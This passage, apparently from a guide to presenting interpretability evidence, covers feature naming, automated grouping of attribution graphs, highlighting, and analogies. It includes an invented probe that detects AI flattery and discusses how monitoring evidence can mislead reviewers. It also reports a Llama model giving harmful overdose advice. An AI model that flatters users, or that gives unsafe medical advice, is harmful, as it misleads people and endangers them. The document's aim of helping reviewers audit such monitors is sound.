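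Some sets of rules defined new, named concepts and used the names in later rules, while others wrote out the conditions in full each time. Going from one concept to five added roughly 20 seconds to the time people needed for a correct answer, and making the rules longer added roughly 10. Repeating the same condition in more of the rules had no significant effect. People were slower with named concepts than with written-out ones, by about 8 seconds for meals and 13 for medicines, although Lage and colleagues had expected named concepts to be quicker.

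None of these changes had a clear effect on accuracy, perhaps because the instructions put accuracy ahead of speed. The participants were online workers, and Lage and colleagues excluded all but 367 of the 900 recruits for failing the practice questions or taking very long over an answer. Each name also appeared only twice after its definition, and readers might well find a name worth learning if a report used it thirty times.

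Interpretability reports often give every feature its own label, and many of those labels appear only once. This suggests that a presenter should name only the features that recur and describe the rest where they come up. Repetition seems to add little work for the reader, so "the feature active on undeserved praise" can appear in the same words five times. Switching to "the sycophancy feature" on the next page would be worse, because the reader would have to work out whether this is a second feature.

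### Where to divide a graph

A presenter can divide an attribution graph or a feature list in at least four ways.

| Division | What it makes easy to see | What it can hide |
|---|---|---|
| By claim | Which evidence supports which conclusion | An experiment or dataset that several claims share |
| By step of the computation | How the prompt leads to the answer | Routes that run side by side |
| By layer | Where in the model each feature sits | Related features in different layers |
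| By related features | What kinds of information were active | Differences between the features in a group |

Reviewers have to accept or reject claims, as METR did when it rated Anthropic's claims one by one, so a report should probably be organized by claim at the top level. Dividing the evidence into steps works well within a claim about a single prompt, such as the path from Dallas to Texas to Austin. Numbered steps would misdescribe addition, though, because earlier research found that language models add numbers along two parallel routes, one for the exact final digit and one for the rough size of the total.

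Dividing the evidence by layer needs the least judgement from the presenter, which makes it useful to a specialist who wants to check the work. It is usually a poor choice for an official, because the features for Texas may be spread over several layers and the official would have to regroup them. The layer can go in the detailed panel for each feature instead.

### Grouping features automatically

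Grouping the features in a graph by hand can take a researcher one to two hours, and which features belong together depends on the prompt. If a model is completing an acronym, for example, three features that respond to "digital" in different contexts can go in one box, because only the word's first letter matters. Several research teams have recently tried to automate this work.

The simplest method groups features by their labels. Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, had a language model write a short description of each feature and then sort the descriptions into named groups. For 97 of 100 prompts like the Dallas one, the model produced a group for the intermediate state or country, at about five cents a graph. Suppressing those groups made the correct answer less likely, so they affected the output.

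Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *ADAG*, grouped a model's neurons by what they do on the prompts under study. Two neurons belong to the same group if the same words in the prompt drive them and they make the same next words more or less likely. Birardi and Paulo (2026), in *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting*, tested each feature on a handful of related prompts and grouped the features by applying fixed rules to the results. A reviewer can trace each of these assignments to a particular threshold, but Birardi and Paulo adjusted the thresholds on pilot cases and did not test how much the groups depend on them.

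All of these methods discard information, including features that fit no group. Birardi and Paulo's graph for the Dallas prompt had 1,182 features, and their method placed 458 of them in eight groups. A human annotator had placed only 21, in five groups. About 53% of the influence from the prompt to the answer passed through the automatic groups, and 30% through the human annotator's groups. Both diagrams look like complete explanations, so a reviewer needs these percentages to know that some of the influence is missing.

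A small diagram can still identify features that affect the model's answer. Birardi and Paulo suppressed the features for another state, amplified those for Texas, and checked whether the model's answer changed to Austin. It did for 38 of 49 states with the hand-made Texas groups, 40 with the automatic groups, and none with random features. They counted a state as a success if any of several combinations of groups worked. In a larger set of swaps that used only automatic groups, the answer changed as intended 73% of the time for state capitals and 78% for book authors, but only 42% for company founders and 19% for painters.

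Grouping can also discard information about where a feature was active. The method of Patel and colleagues ignores layers, positions and links between features. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces features in an image-generating model, merges all appearances of a feature into one node by summing their contributions. The merged node shows that the feature mattered but not where in the prompt or picture it was active, and positive and negative contributions can cancel out. *DifFRACT* keeps separate maps of the positions and calls them essential for human inspection.

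Grouping can also hide features with opposite effects. If one feature promotes an answer and another suppresses it, a group containing both may seem to have little influence. When Arora and colleagues sorted neurons into 16 groups with a standard clustering method, 14.4% of the neuron pairs within groups had entirely opposite effects on the output. Their own method reduced this to 0.1%, though they still had to choose the number of groups by hand.

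A group's name can misdescribe what the group does, even when its features belong together. Arora and colleagues studied a prompt from an impatient user that sometimes leads a Llama model to recommend taking five pills at once. The model gave harmful advice 28% of the time. Switching off a group labelled "pills safety redirect" raised this rate to 88%, as the name suggests. But switching off "medication safety deflection" lowered it to 0%, and switching off "unsafe pill advice framing" raised it to 56%, both the opposite of what a reader would expect. A presenter who uses such names should print the effect of switching off each group beside its name.

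Tidy groups may also explain nothing. Patel and colleagues tried their method on about 200 addition problems, where it should have found the two parallel routes. Only 12 of 1,885 groups had names describing an arithmetic mechanism, and most were named after digits and symbols in the problem. These groups still scored well on the usual automated interpretability test. Given a group's description and ten features, a language model picked the feature that belonged to the group 87% of the time, against 10% by chance. Patel and colleagues conclude that such scores measure whether a group is coherent, and a reviewer should not take a high score as evidence that the graph explains the answer.

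### The flattery evidence, divided by claim

Suppose the presenter of the invented flattery probe has added an attribution graph for one flattering answer. Sections called "Probe", "Suppression" and "Graph" would follow the order of the work, but the reviewer would have to figure out what each was for. A division by claim might look like this, again with invented figures:

A report on a flattery probe could divide its evidence into three parts. The first covers whether the probe can find flattery. It flagged 670 of 10,000 conversations, of which 180 were flattering, and missed another 20 flattering ones. The second covers whether the probe's direction affects flattery. On 100 prompts that invite flattery, suppressing the direction reduced flattering answers from 40 to 22, while suppressing a random direction reduced them to 38. The third covers what led to one flattering answer. The strongest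 links ran from features active on the user's request for feedback, through features active on warm language, to words of praise. The diagram shows 60 of 400 features, which carry 45% of the influence from the prompt to the answer. The first two parts use the same direction, and the same people labelled the conversations and the test answers. If they mistook ordinary warmth for flattery, both results are unreliable.

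A reviewer deciding whether to use the probe for monitoring can stop after part 1 and the note on shared evidence. Someone deciding whether suppression would work as a safeguard needs part 2. Part 3 illustrates a single case and shouldn't much affect either decision. The presenter also doesn't coin names for the features, since each comes up only once.

### When a division misleads

Because parts 1 and 2 have separate headings, a reader might count them as two independent confirmations without the note on shared evidence. Suppose each had a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors were independent, both would be wrong 1% of the time. If the same poor definition of flattery caused every error, both would be wrong 10% of the time.

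The same problem occurs in research on attribution graphs. Uddin, Alam and Pasha (2026), in *Hierarchical Sparse Circuit Extraction from Billion-Parameter Language Models*, repeatedly merge the nodes of a graph to produce versions at several levels of detail. They warn that validation is circular when researchers find a circuit by switching off components and then validate it with the same experiments. This would be hard to notice in a report that covers discovery and validation in separate sections. Presenters can make such overlap visible by listing the data, labels and experiments that different parts share.

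The way features are grouped can also build in the conclusion that the groups seem to support. In the method of Patel and colleagues, the language model that forms the groups sees the prompt and the three most likely next words. It is told to produce a graph that "highlights the main intent and meaning of the prompt" and to drop groups with no clear connection to the prompt's reasoning or the output. Suppose a model praises a poem because the user mentioned being a famous editor. The grouping model might drop features for fame as irrelevant to a question about poetry, and the graph would then show a path from poem to praise that omits the influence an auditor would be looking for.

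Patel and colleagues present the method as a way to generate hypotheses. Their instructions protect groups that represent competing answers and require names to come from the feature descriptions, not the prompt. People who group features by hand run a similar risk, because they often choose the criterion to suit the claim they want to illustrate. At five cents a graph, a presenter could repeat the automatic grouping with the output hidden and report which groups changed. A list of the dropped groups would also help.

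Readers may still never get past the summary. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) sensibly prints reduced diagrams, which the researchers made with help from Claude, and supplies interactive versions of the full circuits for anyone who wants to audit them. But an official may see only the reduced diagram.

Summaries can also build on other summaries. In another experiment, Patel and colleagues automatically grouped the features in 1,000 graphs, then had a language model rate how interesting each graph was, based on the group names and a sample of feature descriptions. People then looked at ten graphs and found two interesting. This is a reasonable way to look for leads, but it can't show that the other 990 contained nothing worrying, because a mistake in the grouping could have hidden a problem from the rating model as well.

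A summary should therefore be accurate for someone who reads nothing else, so it has to state the share of influence left out. Reviewers with more time can open a few groups chosen at random and check whether the features inside match the name. Those with access to the model can also use *CLT-Forge* (2026), a software library for building attribution graphs, to define a group, intervene on all of it at once and see what changes.

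## Drawing attention to the evidence that matters

A reviewer who opens a group of features, or the transcript behind it, still has to find the few lines that bear on the claim. A presenter can help by signalling (marking part of the material and leaving the rest in view) or by selecting (removing the rest). Birardi and Paulo were selecting when they placed 458 of the 1,182 features in their Dallas graph in groups and left out the other 724. Drawing those 724 in grey would have been signalling.

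Signalling is usually safer in an audit, because the reviewer can compare what the presenter marked with what the presenter left unmarked. This advantage shrinks as the material grows, because few people will study 724 grey boxes.

### Headings, colour, arrows, dimming and order

Headings suit long documents, where reviewers read some parts and skip others. The heading "Suppressing the probe's direction reduced flattery on these prompts" is more useful than "Experiment 2" because the reviewer knows what to look for in the paragraph below. A heading that states a finding needs the same qualifications as any other claim, because some reviewers will read only the headings.

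Colour is good for linking related items that sit apart on the page. *The more total cognitive load is reduced by cues, the better retention* (Xie, Wang and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment in which trainees found material easier when matching colours connected the text to parts of a diagram. In a figure that shows a transcript beside feature panels, a presenter could give each panel the same colour as its highlighted words in the transcript.

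An arrow is a good way to mark a single spot in a crowded chart, such as the point on a steering plot where refusals start to rise. It is a poor choice for an attribution graph, because the arrows there already represent influence and a reader could mistake an extra one for a link.

Dimming works better on graphs because the reader can follow one path and still see how many others there are. De Koning and colleagues tested dimming on animations by darkening everything except the part under discussion. According to Xie and colleagues, it improved learning in two studies but not in a third, with no detected effect on mental effort in any of the three.

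The order of the evidence also signals what matters, but order is easy to overlook because nothing on the page marks it. A reviewer who stops early will still see whatever comes first.

It is unclear how many signals to use. In *Is it not too redundant?*, Désiron, Endres and Schneider (2026) gave five groups the same spoken Photoshop tutorial with increasing amounts of visual signalling. Groups with more signals did better on retention and transfer tests but also reported more mental effort. However, the paper also cites a study of printed text and pictures in which light to moderate signalling worked better than none or a lot. The heavier versions in that study also used brighter highlighting, so the amount may not have been the problem. An audit report is closer to printed text than to a Photoshop tutorial, which is a weak reason to use signals sparingly.

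### What signals do for students

Xie and colleagues pooled 32 articles with 3,597 participants, mostly students. Signals improved retention by *d* = 0.27 (95% interval 0.08 to 0.46) and transfer by *d* = 0.34 (0.12 to 0.56). Signals reduced the effort or difficulty learners reported by only *d* = 0.11 (0.02 to 0.19).

Studies in which signals reduced reported load more also tended to find larger gains in learning. For each extra 0.1 reduction in load, retention was about 0.07 higher and transfer 0.06 higher. This fits cognitive load theory, but it is a correlation between studies, and self-reported effort is ambiguous. Xie and colleagues point out that signals may lower the effort learners report by helping them, or raise it by prompting careful study.

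*A meta-analysis of signaling principle in multimedia learning environments* (Alpizar, Adesope and Wong, 2020) found a similar average benefit, *d* = 0.38, from 44 effect sizes in 29 studies with 2,726 participants. Results varied widely between studies, so Alpizar and colleagues looked for conditions that might explain the differences.

The benefit of signals varied with prior knowledge. It was 0.47 for learners who knew little about the subject, and smaller and not statistically significant for those who knew a lot. Richter, Scheiter and Eitel (2016) had found the same pattern in an earlier meta-analysis, with an average correlation of 0.17, equivalent to a *d* of about 0.35. Signals should therefore help an official more than an interpretability specialist, who already knows where to look in an attribution graph.

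The type of signal made no significant difference, so a presenter can choose between colour and arrows on practical grounds. Signals helped most in lessons shorter than three minutes (*d* = 0.59), so they may help less in a system card, which takes much longer to read.

The evidence on pacing is conflicting. Alpizar and colleagues found a larger benefit when learners controlled the pace, as readers of a report do, but Richter and colleagues found a larger benefit when learners didn't control it. *Multimedia Design for Learning*, an overview of 29 reviews, supports Richter and colleagues' finding that good design matters more when the system sets the pace. Alpizar and colleagues examined many conditions one at a time with only 44 effect sizes, so some of the differences they found could be due to chance or to other features of the studies.

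### When the marks are wrong

A teacher who highlights a sentence usually knows that it is correct and important. In an audit, the reviewer also has to assess the presenter's judgement about what is important, and a highlight conveys that judgement without any argument for it. Experiments on lessons provide little evidence about this danger, because the signals in them generally direct learners to the right material.

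Breast screening is a closer comparison. Software marks suspicious areas on a mammogram, an expert reader decides whether to recall the woman for more tests, and a biopsy or later screening shows whether she had cancer. In *Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004), 20 readers judged 60 cases with the software's marks, and another 19 judged the same cases without them. Half the cases were cancers, and the researchers deliberately included 20 cancers that the software had missed. It had marked only the wrong areas on 11 of these and nothing on the other nine.

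| What the software did | Correct decisions by readers who saw the marks | Correct decisions by readers who did not |
|---|---|---|
| Marked the cancer | 81% | 90% |
| Marked only the wrong areas on a cancer case | 53% | 66% |
| Marked nothing on a cancer case | 21% | 46% |
| Marked something on a normal case | 92% | 87% |
| Marked nothing on a normal case | 94% | 88% |

The largest difference was on cancer films without marks, where readers with the software recalled fewer than half as many cancers as readers without it. Some of these cancers may have been impossible to see. When Alberdi and colleagues reclassified six such cases as normal, readers with the software recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers and readers without it recalled 54%, still a large gap.

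Alberdi and colleagues did not assign readers to the two groups at random, because they planned the second group only after seeing the first group's results. The readers who saw the software's marks had also used it in an earlier trial, in which it missed only about a third of the cancers. They may have trusted it more than its performance on these cases justified. Only ten answered a questionnaire afterwards. Four of them thought the software had missed the same proportion of cancers as before, and five thought its marks had been more useful this time.

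*Automation bias in action* (Taib, Partridge and colleagues, 2026) avoids the problem of comparing different readers by testing the same ones twice. Ten British screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, judged 60 cases unaided and then again six weeks later with an AI system. On the 14 cancers that the AI missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% to 39%. Everyone did the unaided round first, so the order could have affected the results, but having seen the cases before would more likely have improved detection.

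A missing mark could mislead an expert in at least two ways. Readers might search less carefully, or they might notice something odd and decide it is harmless because the software didn't mark it. Taib and colleagues tracked readers' eyes and found 0.44 fixations per second on the missed cancers with AI, against 0.47 without. That drop seems too small to explain such a large fall in detection, which makes the second explanation more plausible. However, a slightly shorter search could still skip the spot where the cancer was.

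Marks on healthy tissue did less harm. Readers correctly cleared 39% of the normal cases that the AI had wrongly marked, up from 21% when they worked alone. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes one normal mammogram on which the AI gave its marks suspicion scores of 10% to 35%, and the number of readers who marked a suspicious area fell from six to two. The low scores may have reassured them. Cases with many marks also took longer to read, with a median of 34 seconds for those with four or more marks and 25 seconds for those with none.

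Averages can hide such effects. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed the earlier trial, which had found no significant overall effect when 50 readers judged 180 cases both with and without marks. Marks raised detection of the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points among the 44 less accurate readers, but lowered detection of the 15 hardest cancers by 14.5 points (95% interval 3.4 to 25.7) among the six best readers. The estimate is rough because the analysis was exploratory and the second group was tiny. Still, it suggests that a test of signals should report results separately for skilled readers and hard cases.

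Gommers and colleagues found more favourable results when they compared radiologists' eye movements and performance with and without a newer AI system. In AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*, Gommers concludes that AI can help radiologists decide which areas to prioritise and so improve screening. Marks can direct attention usefully when they are mostly right, but an auditor doesn't know in advance whether they are.

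The parallel with interpretability is imperfect, because none of these readers was auditing an AI model and a reviewer usually spends far longer than half a minute on a finding. On the other hand, a radiologist can examine the whole film, while a reviewer may have no independent way to search the evidence. A transcript with no highlights can look clean, just as a film with no marks can. But if the highlights show where a deception feature was active, their absence shows only that this feature was inactive.

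### Whether warnings and rules help

One obvious precaution is to tell reviewers to examine the material before they look at the marks. According to the review *Modern Breast Cancer Detection*, the US Food and Drug Administration requires radiologists to do this and forbids them to disregard a finding because the software did not mark it. The readers in Alberdi and colleagues' experiment were similarly told to look at the films in the normal way first, but the missing marks still seem to have affected them. Some readers may not have followed the instructions, and nothing stopped them from changing their minds after they saw the marks.

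A warning can help if it is strong enough. In *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection*, Kunar and Watson (2023) found that telling participants about the detection software's drawbacks made no difference in one experiment, but that a stronger warning with stronger instructions reduced their overreliance in the next.

A presenter could also give reviewers an unmarked copy first and ask them to write down what they notice before opening the marked one. This would at least leave a record of any concern that a reviewer later dropped. The best timing is still unsettled in radiology, where Gommers and colleagues are testing whether to show AI information immediately or only on request, according to the Radiological Society of North America's *AI spots more lesions on mammograms*.

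### Why a highlight is not an explanation

Highlights may show where a feature was active, which words influenced the answer, or which words the presenter found interesting. Only the second meaning involves a cause, but all three look the same, so a reader could easily assume that any highlighted word explains the model's behaviour.

Image classifiers raise the same problem. Developers often explain a classifier's decisions with a saliency map, or heatmap, which colours each part of a picture according to an importance score. *Saliency of breast lesions in breast cancer detection using artificial intelligence* compared the areas that such maps highlighted with the lesions that radiologists had outlined, measuring overlap as twice the shared area divided by the sum of the two areas. The median overlap was only 4.2% to 38.0%, depending on the system, although the researchers had expected a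 high overlap and had set the cut-off for each map to maximise it. The most accurate system had the lowest overlap.

The researchers conclude that the systems do not rely mainly on lesions, but the maps may instead misrepresent what the systems rely on. *Expert-Informed, User-Centric Explanations for Machine Learning* (Pazzani, Soltani and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of chest X-rays in which several kinds of saliency map failed tests of usefulness and robustness. A radiologist looking at the map alone could not tell whether the system was relying on something other than lesions or the map was wrong.

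The unmarked areas of a heatmap are just as easy to misread. Pazzani and colleagues trained two networks on the same bird photographs, starting from different random weights. Birdwatchers use two markings to tell one of the species from similar ones, and each network's heatmap highlighted a different marking. A network needs only one sufficient clue, so an unmarked area may still contain good evidence about the bird.

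Experts explaining an image give information that a heatmap leaves out. In *Cognitive Differences in Human and AI Explanation*, Kaufman and Kirsh (2022) recorded 13 radiology practitioners explaining chest X-rays as if to a colleague, a trainee or a medical student. They typically pointed to an area, named what they saw there, said what it suggested about the diagnosis and indicated how sure they were. They often mentioned what else it might be. Their explanations averaged 110 words for fellow specialists and 280 for students. A heatmap doesn't show what order to look at the areas in or why each one matters.

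Pazzani and colleagues found that people prefer labelled arrows, which experts use in bird guides, to heatmaps, and there is some evidence that people learn more from the arrows. When 21 expert birdwatchers rated the helpfulness of explanations out of 7, the median was 6.5 for labelled arrows and 2 for heatmaps. These ratings measure preference, not understanding. The arrows and heatmaps may also have marked different areas, because the arrows followed the style of bird guides while an algorithm drew the heatmaps.

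A second experiment controlled for that. Pazzani and colleagues taught 336 students to tell similar birds apart, and drew the heatmaps by hand so that they highlighted the same features as the labelled arrows. Students who saw heatmaps learned no faster than students who were told only the right answer. Students who saw the arrows needed significantly fewer attempts. The labelled arrows may have worked because they added information as well as showing students where to look. Neither experiment tested whether people mistake highlighted areas for causes.

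This is a reason for presenters to explain beside each highlight what it marks and why it matters. Suppose the flattery probe gives a high score to the word "wonderful" in a reply to a student's essay. If the presenter only colours the word yellow, the reviewer may conclude that the model was flattering the student. A note beside the word could show the reviewer that the probe was wrong: "Probe score above the threshold here. The people who labelled this conversation judged the praise deserved."

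### The flattery evidence, marked up twice

In the invented flattery example, a presenter could steer the reader without changing or removing a word. Here the bold type shows what the presenter chose to mark:

> The probe **found 180 of the 200 flattering conversations**, but 490 of its 670 flags were wrong. On 100 prompts that invite flattery, suppressing the probe's direction **reduced flattering answers from 40 to 22**, while suppressing a random direction reduced them to 38. We have not tested whether suppression also reduces deserved praise.

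A reviewer who skims the bold type comes away with much the same impression as from the careless write-up that claimed to have found the flattery mechanism. The presenter could reply, truthfully, that the page includes every limitation. The same words with fairer marks look like this:

> The probe **found 180 of the 200 flattering conversations** and missed 20. It flagged 670 conversations in all, and **490 of those flags were wrong**. On 100 prompts that invite flattery, suppressing the probe's direction **reduced flattering answers from 40 to 22**, while suppressing a random direction reduced them to 38. **We have not tested whether suppression also reduces deserved praise.**

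Someone who skims this version learns that the probe raises many false alarms and that the suppression result has an untested rival explanation. The presenter has left the 20 misses and the random direction unmarked, because if everything were marked, the reader would again have to work out what matters. Choosing what to mark is also a judgement, and it depends on the decision the reader has to make. If a reviewer wants to know whether the probe could miss a dangerous conversation, the presenter should put the 20 misses in bold.

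Marking evidence for the claim in one colour and evidence against it in another would make the balance easier to see, and would make a page with only one colour look suspicious. The presenter should also add a word or symbol to each mark for readers who can't distinguish the colours or who print the page in black and white.

### Saying how the examples were chosen

Write-ups about features and probes usually include a few example passages, and those examples involve both selection and signalling. Suppose the presenter illustrates the flattery probe with three flagged conversations, all of which are flattering. Only 180 of the 670 flags were right, so the chance of drawing three correct ones at random is

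(180/670) × (179/669) × (178/668) ≈ 0.02.

The presenter almost certainly didn't choose the examples at random, and may have taken those with the highest scores. This can be reasonable, since high-scoring examples show most clearly what the probe responds to. But a reviewer who doesn't know how the examples were chosen will overestimate how often the probe is right.

Random examples can leave out rare failures. Ten conversations drawn at random from the 9,330 that the probe didn't flag would have only about a 2% chance of including any of the 20 misses. To show what a miss looks like, the presenter has to choose from the known misses.

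A presenter who shows examples should therefore disclose the following:

- **How many there were to choose from**, as in "3 of 670 flagged conversations".
- **Who or what chose them, and by what rule.** If a person picked them after reading the results, the write-up should admit it. The same goes for examples that someone swapped out because they were confusing.
- **How typical they are.** Examples with the highest scores should appear beside a random draw from all the flags, and beside some known failures if there are any.
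- **What the highlighting measures**, including the threshold and the colour scale. If software scales the colours separately for each conversation, a top score of 0.2 in one can look as dark as a top score of 0.9 in another.
- **What the lack of a highlight means.** The presenter may have checked the passage and found nothing, or may not have checked it at all.

The full set of examples should also be available without highlights, at least to reviewers who have permission to see the conversations. The disclosure itself can be short. For the flattery probe, it might read:

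> We show 12 conversations: the three with the highest probe scores, six drawn at random from the 670 flags, and three drawn at random from the 20 misses. A script made the random draws, and we replaced none of them. We ran the probe on every word and highlighted those that scored above the flagging threshold, using the same colour scale throughout.

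## Explaining model internals by analogy

Headings and colour can show a reviewer where the evidence is, but they do little to help an official who doesn't know what a probe does. Presenters often try to explain such concepts with an analogy, such as comparing activations to brain activity. An analogy gives the reader many ideas at once, some of which may be wrong.

### How an analogy works

Psychologists often explain analogy as structure mapping, a theory that Dedre Gentner published in 1983. Gentner (2025) explains in *Analogy* that an analogy holds when two sets of things share the same internal relations, whether or not the things are alike. A common classroom example compares an electric circuit with plumbing. The battery corresponds to a pump, the wires to pipes and the current to flowing water. A battery looks nothing like a pump, but a narrow pipe restricts water much as a resistor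 restricts current, so someone who understands pipes can work out what a resistor does. Gentner and Smith (2012) contrast this with surface similarity, such as that between a dishwasher and a clothes dryer, which may look alike but work quite differently.

Readers also draw inferences that the presenter never intended. A learner told that electricity is like water might expect it to pour out of a cut wire, as water pours out of a cut pipe. Gentner therefore recommends checking an analogy before relying on it. Each part of the familiar system should correspond to one part of the unfamiliar one, and the relations between the parts should match too. The inferences should be relevant to what the reader is trying to do and should not contradict anything already known about the unfamiliar system. *It Is Like Finding a Polar Bear in the Savannah!* (He, Balayn and colleagues, 2022) adds that the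 reader has to know the familiar system well.

The first analogy that comes to mind may not pass these tests. Gentner describes an experiment by Trench and Minervino in which people had to argue persuasively about a situation that resembled the plot of a film they had seen. 70% used the film in their argument when the situation also looked like the film on the surface, compared with 30% when only the underlying relations matched. A presenter explaining an artificial neural network may likewise think of the brain because of the word "neural".

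### What analogies do for students

Teachers have good reason to use analogies and comparisons. Alfieri, Nokes-Malach and Schunn (2013), in *Learning Through Case Comparisons*, pooled 57 experiments and found that people commonly learned more from comparing cases than from studying them one at a time. Rittle-Johnson, Star and Durkin (2017), in *The Power of Comparison in Mathematics Instruction*, cite studies showing this benefit in a wide range of learners, from babies learning to tell dogs from cats to business students learning to negotiate contracts.

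Comparison seems to work by drawing attention to relations. In an example from Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues (2009), people asked to describe cigarettes mentioned paper and tobacco, while people who compared cigarettes with time bombs noticed that both do their damage after a delay. A presenter could use the same effect without an everyday analogy by printing a flattering answer beside one that gives deserved praise and asking what differs.

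Analogies also have drawbacks, some of which would matter in an audit. *Learning with Analogy and Elaborative Interrogation*, by McDaniel and Donnelly, reports that in earlier work, an analogy in a science text helped readers draw correct inferences, but they learned fewer of the facts. Highlighting key words along with the analogy made up for the loss. A presenter who uses an analogy to explain the flattery probe should therefore also highlight the numbers, including the 490 wrong flags.

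Readers who already know the subject may do worse with an analogy. In *Analogy with knowledgeable learners*, Donnelly and McDaniel (2000) tested college students on concepts they had met before. The analogy helped when the text made it hard for students to connect the material with what they knew, but lowered their scores when the text made this easy. This resembles expertise reversal, though the students were not experts. In *Teaching by Analogy*, Gray and Holyoak (2021) advise teachers to consider students' prior knowledge.

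An analogy can also make it harder for readers to judge their own understanding. In experiments reported in *When Analogies Harm* (Wiley, Jaeger and colleagues, 2018), students read several science texts, rated how well they understood each one and then took tests. Some based their ratings on whether they could explain the process, and others on cues such as how interesting the text was. When the texts contained analogies, the second group could be poor at telling which texts they had understood. A reviewer who enjoys an analogy could likewise misjudge how well they understand a finding.

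### Analogies in a skin-cancer task

The most direct test of analogies for explaining AI used laypeople. In it, He and colleagues first collected 600 analogies from 100 online workers, who filled in templates to explain how an image classifier might use what it detected in an image. For example, a worker could explain why chocolate suggests high-calorie food by naming a different pair of things, one of which is "definitely a sign of" the other.

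Five people with at least basic knowledge of machine learning then rated 294 of the analogies. Among the factually correct ones, average ratings out of 5 were high for familiarity (4.19) and simplicity (4.11) but lower for helpfulness (3.23). The lowest average, 2.66, was for how well the parts of the analogy corresponded to what it was meant to explain. Laypeople had therefore been better at finding familiar comparisons than at matching them to the concept part by part.

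The raters also disagreed with each other about helpfulness. Their agreement was 0.14, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. One analogy compared the rarity of lemon in high-calorie food with the irrelevance of hair for recognising a human. Two raters gave it 5 for helpfulness, two gave it 1 and one gave it 2. By Gentner's tests it is a poor analogy, because being rare and being irrelevant are different relations. A presenter who asks one colleague whether an analogy is helpful learns little about what other readers will think.

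In the second stage, He, Balayn and colleagues (2024), in *Opening the Analogical Portal to Explainability*, asked 280 people to decide whether skin lesions in 14 photographs were benign or malignant. Participants answered alone, saw an AI system's advice and could then change their answer. The AI was right on 10 of the 14. There were five versions of the advice:

- The first gave the AI's answer with no explanation.
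- The second listed visual features of the lesion and rated each as strong or moderate evidence.
- The third explained in plain words what each feature meant, for example that one kind of streak is definitely a sign of malignancy.
- The fourth added an analogy to the plain explanation, such as that a beak is a definite sign of a bird.
- The fifth gave the plain explanation and showed the analogy only if the participant clicked a button.

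Good advice should lead people to switch to the AI's answer when only the AI is right, and to keep their own when only they are right. The table gives the average rates.

| Explanation | Switched to correct advice | Kept a correct answer against wrong advice | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 32% | 63% |
| Strength of evidence | 49% | 48% | 64% |
| Plain explanation | 70% | 35% | 65% |
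| Plain explanation and analogy | 54% | 39% | 62% |
| Analogy on request | 58% | 43% | 63% |

The plain explanation was best at getting people to accept correct advice, and adding an analogy removed most of the gain. He et al. warn that the plain explanation may also have caused overreliance, because people who saw it kept only 35% of their correct answers when the AI was wrong. But the differences between groups on this measure could have been due to chance, and people with no explanation kept even fewer. The benefit is also uncertain, since final accuracy was almost the same in every group. Because the AI was usually right, anything that made people follow it more often would have looked like an improvement in cases where they disagreed with it.

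The analogies didn't improve understanding either. Afterwards, the four groups that had seen explanations scored about the same when choosing which features went with malignant and benign lesions. All four took longer and reported more mental effort than the group with no explanation.

He and colleagues suggest several reasons for the result. Many participants relied on intuition, for instance by calling a lesion malignant if the picture made them uncomfortable. People who found the analogies unhelpful most often said they couldn't connect them with the medical task. One participant thought they stated the obvious. An analogy that seemed implausible may also have made the AI's advice look less trustworthy. Of the people who had to ask for the analogy, 52% found it helpful, compared with 25% of those who always saw it.

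The analogies themselves were also weak. The beak analogy shows only that one thing can be a reliable sign of another, which the previous sentence had already stated plainly, so readers can infer nothing more from it about streaks or skin. He and colleagues advise against analogies when the original task involves only everyday ideas or has no clear relations to map. Their experiment is therefore good evidence against adding a comparison to a sentence that was already clear, but poor evidence about richer analogies, such as the one between circuits and plumbing.

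### Analogies for a system's accuracy

An earlier pair of experiments used analogies to explain an AI system's accuracy. He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, had 281 people judge loan applications with the system's advice. Some participants saw only the advice, some also read that the system was 75% accurate, and some read that this was about as reliable as a five-day weather forecast, the AstraZeneca covid vaccine or the punctuality of French trains.

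Neither the percentage nor the analogies significantly affected how much people relied on the system. But people who saw an analogy made worse decisions. They were correct 48% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw the percentage alone and 54% for those who saw neither. The system was right on 7 of the 10 applications, so most people would have done better by following it.

One possible cause is that readers transferred their feelings about the familiar thing to the AI. One participant distrusted weather forecasts and so distrusted the system. A second experiment, in which 248 people saw all three analogies, gives little support for this as a general explanation. Participants were far more familiar with forecasts than with French trains, and trusted the vaccine most, but they relied on the system about equally whichever analogy they saw. He and colleagues think it more likely that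 people overestimated their own skill at judging loans, and that the analogies made the risk of following the system more vivid. Many people may not have needed help understanding the number. Of the 57 participants who commented negatively on the analogies, 14 said the percentage was enough.

Analogies have helped somewhat more in research on medical risk. In a study by Galesic and Garcia-Retamero that He and colleagues describe, comparisons such as a car alarm's effect on theft helped people solve medical problems. People who were good with numbers improved on the hard problems, and those who were less good improved on the easy ones. These participants had to reason about the risk, which may be why understanding it better helped them more than it helped people who could ignore the AI and trust their own judgement.

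The participants in both loan experiments and the skin-cancer task were online workers. No experiment seems to have tested how people who audit AI models read the same finding with and without an everyday analogy. The nearest study of technical readers is *Analogies and Feature Attributions for Model Agnostic Explanation of Similarity Learners* (Ramamurthy, Dhurandhar and colleagues, 2022). Its 41 participants, mostly from data science, engineering and business analytics, had to predict how similar a model would judge two sentences to be. One type of explanation showed them other pairs of sentences with the model's score for each. For example, if one sentence in the original pair gave extra context, participants might see another pair with the same difference.

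Participants predicted the model's judgement significantly better with these pairs than with examples chosen by an existing method. The study tested participants' understanding, but all of them had some explanation, so it can't show how well people would have predicted without one. Ramamurthy and colleagues call the pairs analogies, but the examples come from the same model and the same task, which makes them closer to the compared cases that help students. A second example from the model will probably help technical reviewers more than a comparison with trains or vaccines.

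### Four common analogies for model internals

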